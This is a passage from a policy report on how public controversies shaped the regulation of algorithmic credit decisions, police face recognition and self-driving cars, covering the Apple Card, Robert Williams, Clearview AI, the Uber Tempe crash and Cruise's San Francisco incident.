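Under Annex III of the AI Act, AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score are high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Lenders are among the private companies that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

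The Apple Card is not sold in the EU, but a system like Goldman Sachs's would probably be covered by the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count systems that assess people for loans or higher credit card limits as high-risk. They leave out premium credit cards, holiday loans and systems used only to set prices, unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness. A lender with a separate pricing system could therefore charge some groups more, as in the American mortgage study, without that system counting as high-risk.

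The fraud exception is wide. Under the draft guidelines, a system intended mainly to detect fraud is exempt even if the lender also uses its output to judge creditworthiness. One argument for this is that fraud checks protect customers and a detailed explanation could help criminals. But an applicant whom the system wrongly suspects of fraud can be refused a loan without the protection given to someone with a low credit score. False suspicion of fraud was the main harm in the Dutch childcare scandal, and the Act's entry on public benefits has no fraud exception.

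The Commission proposed the credit category in April 2021, a month after the New York report cleared Goldman Sachs. The proposal's explanatory text listed race, disability, age and sexual orientation as possible grounds of discrimination, but not sex. Legislators added gender later. If the Apple Card had prompted the category, sex would probably have been on the list from the start, so the 1995 directive is a more likely origin.

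When the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, told Euronews (2025) that people could be denied a loan because of a biased model. Borrowers have some protection until those duties start in December 2027. The GDPR still applies, and a 2023 consumer credit directive set 20 November 2026 as the date from which people can ask for a human to review an automated credit assessment.

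### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The original would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops that duty, though companies remain liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws.

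From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires businesses to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, including lending decisions. If the result is unfavourable, the business must explain the tool's role within 30 days and let the person correct wrong data. It must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Fraud prevention is exempt here too.

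This law comes closest to covering Jamie Hansson's complaint. An unfavourable result includes a decision that materially restricts access to a service, and a limit of $57.24 could well count. Worse terms count only if they are likely to limit access, so an extra $158 a year on a mortgage probably would not count. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, California's rules start on the same day but cover only the "provision or denial" of a service, and only where the tool substantially replaces human judgement. A low limit on an approved card may not qualify under those rules.

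Even so, nothing in the Colorado law points specifically to the Apple Card. Its wording on worse terms also applies to jobs, housing and the other areas the law covers, and American anti-discrimination laws have covered most of those areas for decades.

Its practical effect is still uncertain. The financial trade association SIFMA (2026) asked the state to let businesses refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials, if they disclose the criteria. The attorney general, who must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply.

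### The retreat from disparate impact

The biggest recent change in American credit law was the opposite of what the Apple Card's critics wanted. Regulation B had included an "effects test", its version of disparate impact, since 1977. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, according to the National Consumer Law Center. A year later the CFPB removed the test from Regulation B. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

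The change took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic applies to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its decisions. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are suing to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, and says the CFPB's reading may well win there because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

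KPMG (2026) notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible under some other laws, including the Fair Housing Act and state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not ordinary credit cards. If someone made Hansson's complaint today, an investigator relying on Regulation B alone could ask whether the bank meant to discriminate, but not whether a neutral policy had an unjustified effect on women. New York's 400,000 applications were most useful for answering the second question.

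### A mistaken story and a real gap

The Apple Card complaints did expose a real problem. Customers could get an unreasonably low credit limit with no useful explanation, and they could not appeal for six months. Goldman Sachs ended the wait within days, which it might not have done for someone less famous. But this changed only one bank's policy, and no rule on credit can be confidently traced to the affair.

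The affair also drew attention to people who needed help less than others. According to the department, those who first raised the alarm had generally had no trouble getting credit. Almost everyone who complained to the department did so because past experience had led them to expect a better offer. People with little credit history are less likely to have that expectation. The public argument was much more about whether a secret algorithm discriminated by sex than about whether the underlying credit records were any good. Lenders can avoid sex discrimination in the narrow sense by leaving sex out of the algorithm.

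A less publicised problem with the Apple Card was better documented. In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million in total, partly for mishandling customers' disputes over transactions. It said the companies' failures had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

Although its investigation did not confirm the complaint, the New York regulator wrote in its report that credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed "strengthening and modernization". Five years later, the federal government removed the effects test.

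## What happens when attention fades: face recognition in policing

The Apple Card affair produced no clear rule for lawmakers to weaken later, but police use of face recognition did. About two dozen American states and local governments restricted it between 2019 and 2021, according to Carrier Management (2022). By July 2022, Virginia and New Orleans had already relaxed bans that had taken effect the year before.

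### From a photograph to an arrest

Police usually run face recognition searches after a crime. An officer submits a "probe" image, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a set of numbers and scores how similar they are to the numbers for each photograph in a database. It then returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An examiner looks through the list and may pass one name to the detective as a lead.

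Even very accurate software produces false leads when the database is large. Suppose a database holds photographs of 10 million people, and the software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons. One search makes 10 million comparisons, so it returns ten false matches on average. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, the police have eleven candidates, ten of them innocent. Otherwise, all the candidates are innocent. Software that made a tenth as many errors would still return one false match per search on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Some systems set no minimum similarity score and always return the closest faces, however poor the resemblance.

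An innocent person on a face recognition system's list of possible matches is there because he closely resembles the culprit. If a detective puts him in a photo line-up, a witness may choose him because of the same resemblance. The line-up then looks like independent confirmation, although it mostly repeats the first piece of evidence. A magistrate who sees only "match" and "identified by witness" on a warrant application may well sign it.

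### Robert Williams and Clearview AI

On 9 January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition search had matched a still from the shop's video to his driver's licence photograph. Someone who worked for the shop but had not been there during the theft then picked him out of six photographs, as BridgeDetroit reports. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented Williams in a lawsuit alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Prosecutors dropped the case against him, which became public on 24 June 2020, when the New York Times published a report by Kashmir Hill.

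On 18 January, Hill had also exposed Clearview AI, a small company that had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites without permission and sold police the ability to search them. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using Clearview within a year, mostly without telling the public. Its database covered almost anyone with a picture online, whereas arrest photographs cover only people the police have arrested before.

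### Which events led to the bans

The two cases became public during a longer dispute, and the dates rule out some effects people might attribute to them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | *Gender Shades* reports racial and sex differences in the accuracy of face software |
| May 2019 | San Francisco bans face recognition by city departments |
| September 2019 | Detroit adopts its first policy on face recognition |
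| December 2019 | The US government publishes tests of false matches by race and sex |
| 9 January 2020 | Detroit police arrest Williams |
| 18 January 2020 | The New York Times exposes Clearview |
| 25 May 2020 | A Minneapolis police officer murders George Floyd |
| 8–11 June 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limit sales of face recognition |
| 24 June 2020 | Williams's story appears, and Boston's council votes for a ban |

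*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Campaigners often cited the study to oppose police face recognition searches, although guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published more direct evidence in December 2019. Its researchers compared pairs of photographs and found that many programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate programs.

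San Francisco passed its ban in 2019 (Fortune, 2019), before either of the 2020 cases. It was the first American city to do so, and thirteen others in California, Massachusetts and Maine followed, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills, Cities and States Take up*. The companies made their promises about two weeks after Floyd's murder and about two weeks before anyone outside Detroit knew of Williams. Boston's council voted on the day Hill's article appeared, but its members had already introduced the ordinance. Carrier Management attributes the wave of restrictions to the accuracy studies and the Black Lives Matter protests, which fits these dates better than either the Williams or the Clearview case does.

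The New Orleans council passed a ban in 2020 after the police admitted hiding their use of face recognition from the council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation. Clearview's exposure had a narrow effect in New Jersey, where the attorney general told police within a week to stop using the company's app.

### Detroit's rules on corroboration

Detroit's police commissioners had already decided in 2019 that a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. They also limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions. The police ran the search that matched Williams before that policy existed, but arrested him after it took effect. The requirement for more evidence than a match therefore did not come from his case.

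The 2019 policy had a serious gap because a line-up could count as the extra evidence it required. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search and a photo line-up both pointed to her. The department tightened its rules that August, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024).

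Williams's settlement with Detroit in June 2024 made the stricter rules enforceable in court. The city paid him $300,000, though Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that he had at first wanted only an apology and a change of policy. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), bars detectives from arresting anyone, or requesting a warrant, based only on a match and a line-up. They need independent evidence before they can hold the line-up. They also may not show photographs to people who did not witness the crime, a rule that closely fits what happened to Williams.

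Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and the detective must attach a report on it to any warrant request. The report lists anything that makes the probe image unreliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face, and includes a warning that any result is false if the culprit is not in the database. The police also had to audit every arrest and warrant since 2017 that followed a lead from a face search.

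Detroit's police made 115 search requests in 2020, and ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The 2025 total was 91% lower than the 2023 total, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits the stricter policy for the fall. The settlement cannot explain all of it, since the settlement took effect halfway through 2024, after the 2023 changes. The department says it has finished the audit, but it did not give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

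### Virginia and New Orleans change their minds

Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police from using face recognition unless the legislature authorised it. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported that lawmakers voted to lift the ban eight months after it took effect. The companies that sell the software had little say in the original law, but Carrier Management reports that their lobbyists "came prepared" a year later, and that the ban's sponsor thought they wanted a model for defeating bans across the country. This is roughly what Baumgartner and Jones would expect once public attention moves on and an issue returns to the people with a permanent interest in it.

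The new law still forbade live surveillance and the use of a match as probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest. Under the Code of Virginia, the software must also achieve "at least 98 percent true positives" in a NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. A true positive means the software finds the right person when that person is in the database. The 98% figure does not limit how many wrong people the software returns when the culprit is not in the database, and many false leads arise this way.

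Hardly any police department in Virginia seems to have used its new freedom to adopt face recognition. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that none had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, 151 of 154 departments said they had not used it, most often because they lacked the money or had never considered it. Only a handful cited the rules. The other three departments said they had used it. Two had withheld their data because of continuing investigations, and the third had not known it had to report. The state relied on departments to report their own use, and the reporting requirement was due to expire in July 2026.

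New Orleans police asked the city council to repeal its ban on face recognition after homicides had risen by 67% over two years. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to allow searches in investigations of violent crime, according to Police Magazine (2022). From early 2023 the police also received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit network with about 200 cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. At least 34 arrests followed, and the police reported none of them to the council, although the 2022 ordinance required them to, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*.

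The New Orleans police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the facial recognition alerts in April 2025 because they might be illegal, and the Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May. This second scandal led two council members to propose looser rules that would give the police wider powers, but one of them withdrew the ordinance in August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

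Project NOLA still sends matches to state and federal agencies. Its founder says it also gives the city's police "unsolicited" tips, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). In the same report, law professor Ryan Calo said that private surveillance could get around the constitutional limits on the police.

California banned face recognition on police body cameras in 2019, but state senators had set the ban to expire on 1 January 2023. News reports of smash-and-grab robberies made it harder for campaigners to win an extension, and the ban lapsed.

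### Getting around a ban

A city can usually ban only its own departments from using face recognition. San Francisco's police asked other agencies to run at least five searches after the city's 2019 ban, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, which drew on a Washington Post investigation. None produced a match. FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* reported that Austin's police made at least 13 such requests after their city's 2020 ban. These numbers are small, and the bans may have prevented many other searches. But the Post found the requests only by examining police documents, so the true number may be higher.

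In March 2024, San Francisco's voters approved a measure that, according to SFist (2024), lets police fly drones equipped with face recognition. Since then, some cities have moved to restrict the technology and others to expand its use. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* that Milwaukee's police department now bans it, but cases in which officers had already used it are still in the courts. Kansas City, Missouri, plans to put face recognition cameras on its buses, Mcmurray (2026) reported in June in *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate*.

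The technology companies' promises have lasted longer than Virginia's ban, but they covered less. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its face recognition software in June 2020 and extended it indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law on the subject, which Congress has not done. IBM promised to stop selling "general purpose" face recognition, then in 2023 signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometric system that included face matching. Specialists such as Idemia, Clearview and Detroit's former supplier, DataWorks Plus, made no such promise and kept selling to the police.

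Detroit's rules have so far held better than those in Virginia or New Orleans, most likely because somebody can enforce them without public attention. The city must send any proposed change to the ACLU, which can help Williams take a breach to the judge. In San Francisco, by contrast, outsiders first had to find out that the police had asked another agency for a search. But the court's power to enforce Detroit's settlement and the city's promise not to weaken the rules both end in June 2028.

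### Wrongful arrests up to 2026

In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after false matches, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* later listed fourteen. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts Robert Dillon, who sued in June 2026, as the fifteenth. Dillon is white, but most of the others are Black. Dillon had told police in 2023 that he was more than 300 miles away when someone tried to lure a child from a restaurant, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

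These counts are minimums, since police often do not have to disclose a search and a case may take years to become public. They also do not measure how often searches go wrong, because nobody knows how many searches American police make.

One of the worst known cases began in July 2025, when US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in North Dakota. She said she had never been there or on an aeroplane. A&E (2026) reported that police in West Fargo had run the photograph on the suspect's identity card through Clearview. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI* (2026) reported that Lipps spent nearly six months in jail and that the police took eight months to admit what had gone wrong. Her lawsuit alleges that they treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts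 lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*).

No federal statute specifically governs police face recognition, though at least 15 states have rules. The Constitution also limits its use in every state, and in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that it forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge let Alain Vizcay Osorio continue his suit against the detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud. The detective denies wrongdoing, and there has been no trial. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face recognition matches in arrest warrants.

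According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's own department already treated matches only as leads. If so, its rule was much like Detroit's in 2019 and failed in much the same way. A duty to corroborate does little good if only the officers who want the arrest check for compliance.

### The case for police use

Police value face recognition because it can give them a name when they have only a picture. Michigan's state police argue that without it, examiners would have to compare images by hand, which would make investigations slower and more expensive. In New Orleans, Kirkpatrick pointed to the escape of ten inmates in May 2025, when face recognition helped to track one of them, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Accuracy has also improved a great deal since 2019, which has weakened the case for bans that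 politicians had justified by the software's errors.

London offers some of the best evidence for live use of face recognition. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests with the help of the system, which gave ten false alerts. The force compares faces with a limited watchlist and requires a close match, and an officer checks each alert on the spot, so a mistake usually delays someone by a few minutes. The arrest total does not show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people, but ten cases are too few to measure bias reliably. The result was clearer in tests of the program that British police use to search their national database of arrest photographs. At one setting, 0.04% of searches for white people returned a false match, compared with 4.0% for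 Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

Even an accurate system is open to the other main objection, that the police scan millions of people they do not suspect of anything. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the technology. The court did not ban it, and police forces rewrote their policies and expanded its use. When the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025, forces were still relying on common-law powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law.

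### The European bans

Two prohibitions on face recognition in Article 5 of the EU AI Act predate the nudification ban and have applied since February 2025. One forbids AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or security cameras, which closely describes Clearview's business. The Commission's draft of April 2021 did not include this prohibition, although Clearview had been notorious for more than a year. The European Parliament added it in 2023. Clearview therefore probably shaped this rule, but only after a delay.

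The scraping ban covers how a company builds a database, but it may not stop a police force from searching one that already exists. Data protection law may prevent such searches, and regulators in several EU countries have fined Clearview under it, including the Dutch authority, which imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and says the law does not apply to it.

The other prohibition concerns live identification by police in public places. The idea is older than the Clearview scandal. Two days before that story, the press reported that the Commission was considering a ban of up to five years on face recognition in such places. The final rule has three exceptions. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to act against an imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism; and to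 look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it in advance. In an urgent case police may start without approval, but they must request approval within 24 hours.

This prohibition does not cover police searches of recorded footage. The Act classes such searches as high-risk and will forbid basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a match. That rule is close to Detroit's duty to corroborate, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 with the other high-risk duties. A force can avoid the stricter rule on live identification by waiting and searching the recording later, provided the delay is genuine.

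### What a rule about faces leaves out

Rules that cover only one technology, like the definitions of AI that leave out Robodebt, do not apply when police get the same result by other means. Virginia's law covers software that compares "a person's facial features", so it does not cover a tool that follows someone from camera to camera by build, clothes and hair. Veritone sells such a tool, and some American police forces use it.

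Predictive policing can also send officers to the wrong person or place, even without face recognition. Some programs use records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they record more crime there, and the program may then send them back even if other neighbourhoods have as much crime. New Orleans and Santa Cruz restricted both predictive policing and face recognition in 2020, but most city bans on face recognition did not mention predictive policing.

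At a later stage, some American judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when deciding bail or sentences. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true, because if one group has a higher rearrest rate, an imperfect score generally cannot have equal error rates and also mean the same thing for each group. A better camera or a second examiner would not settle which kind of fairness a court should choose.

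Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, and it probably doesn't cover a score like COMPAS, which also uses a defendant's criminal record.

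## Changing permits and reporting duties after a crash: autonomous vehicles

Police often do not have to disclose a face recognition search that leads to a wrongful arrest. A car crash on a public street is harder to conceal, and the agencies that regulate cars can act within days. They can therefore take one company's cars off the road after a single crash, before anyone has drafted a rule, though the crash may change nothing for other companies.

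### Permits, recalls and reporting orders

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, so a self-driving car falls under both. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a human operator in the car, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. It can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. Suspensions have no set length, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

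Carmakers certify new models themselves and do not need federal approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, intervenes if a defect makes a model unreasonably dangerous. The company must then recall the vehicles, which for software usually means sending out an update. NHTSA can also order companies to file reports without the long process of making a regulation.

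Many of these duties depend on how much of the driving a system does. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) uses a scale from the engineering body SAE. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 1 system can either steer or control the car's speed, and a Level 2 system can do both, but the driver must pay attention the whole time. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 3 driver must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system needs no such driver within the conditions it was built for, and a Level 5 system would work everywhere.

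The line between Levels 2 and 3 depends on what the company intends the system to do, not on how well it drives. NHTSA treats a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished version is meant to be one, even with a safety operator at the wheel. Tesla has told California that its Full Self-Driving software is Level 2, so customers have used it on city streets without the company needing the kind of permit required for a robotaxi.

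### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

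| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around it |
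| 1.2 | Found a bicycle fully in its path, too late to steer around, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it often treated her as stationary, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators for this.

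Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not warn the operator during that second. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

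Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with this braking switched on. The car missed the woman in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy or slow down considerably before hitting it.

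The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also held that people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, and that Uber had done too little about this. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. The board listed the company's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's own actions and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator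 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### What three states did after Tempe

Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing. By November 2019 the state had not changed its rules for anyone else, so another company could still test as Uber had.

Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, went further. In July 2018 it published guidance on testing, and the officials who wrote it told the NTSB that the crash had influenced them significantly. The text supports their account, since one requirement closely matches the failure. A company that wants to test at over 25 mph must put two people in the front of the car or give a single operator extra training. Uber had used one operator on a road with a 45 mph limit. In 2016 the state had already set up the group that wrote the guidance, so some guidance was probably coming anyway. The guidance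 was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for a permit.

Dates alone don't show that a crash caused a policy change. California began accepting applications for testing without an operator in April 2018, two weeks after the crash, but it had completed the rules for that testing in February.

The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to judge whether each assessment was good enough. NHTSA left the assessments voluntary. Uber's own testing practices changed more than the federal rules did. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention live and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also limited the tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

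### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 assistance had been in use within the previous 30 seconds. No single crash explains the order, which came more than three years after the Tempe crash, while the agency was also looking into a series of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Several American states have since given frontier AI developers a comparable duty to report incidents.

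Under the current version, companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed, and companies must report many lesser crashes monthly, including those likely to have caused over $1,000 of damage. The maximum penalty is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

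The 2025 amendment introduced the five-day limit. Before then, the most serious crashes had to be reported within one day. The amendment also dropped the duty to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. If a driver using Level 2 assistance slides into a ditch and the car needs towing, but nobody goes to hospital and no airbag inflates, the manufacturer no longer has to tell NHTSA, although a robotaxi company would have to report the same crash.

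NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let companies "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The law firm Sidley wrote in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that some people had expected the agency to repeal the order altogether. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the exemptions, and complained that the amendment did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

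The order is still temporary. NHTSA had planned to propose making it permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, but the version issued on 24 April 2025 runs for only three years. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (May 2026), the agency asked for renewed clearance to collect the reports. Consumer Reports supported mandatory reporting in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

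The reports can reveal a crash that deserves investigation, or the same mistake in several cars with the same software. They cannot show which company is safest, because they do not include the number of miles driven. Suppose one fleet has 10 crashes in a million miles and another has 30 in ten million. The second fleet would appear three times as often in the data, even though its crash rate is less than a third of the first's.

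A company whose cars transmit data after a crash will also learn of more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. NHTSA found that some companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, which makes comparisons between the two categories less reliable.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph about three seconds later. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with California's utilities commission.

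The taxi's behaviour after the impact was harder to excuse. Just before the impact, the sensors used to locate a collision detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over to the edge of the road after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. After a momentary stop, the taxi drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. It stopped for good only because her body had made one wheel turn differently from the others, which registered as a fault. Exponent noted that an attentive human would have felt the impact and not driven on without investigating.

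By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what employees had told officials, and filed the firm's report along with Exponent's. Employees had decided to show regulators a 45-second video without explaining it. Internet problems probably stopped some officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators and could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen.

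California DMV (2023) stated that the video it initially saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. It obtained the longer video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit on 24 October. It said that the cars might not respond safely when a person was hurt, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge the cars' safety. It suspended Cruise's permit for public use on the same day, partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

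The dragging alone might have justified the suspension, but the DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted. Quinn Emanuel attributed the order to a "proverbial self-inflicted wound". If Cruise had explained the dragging on the first day, the DMV might have settled for a software fix and a shorter pause.

The reporting order gave federal officials grounds for a separate case. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the follow-up it filed ten days after the crash did not correct the omission. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the first report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, so the agency had the missing facts, but not in the written account the order required. Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay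 a $500,000 criminal fine. It also agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*).

The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to fix their software. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited cost and competition, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

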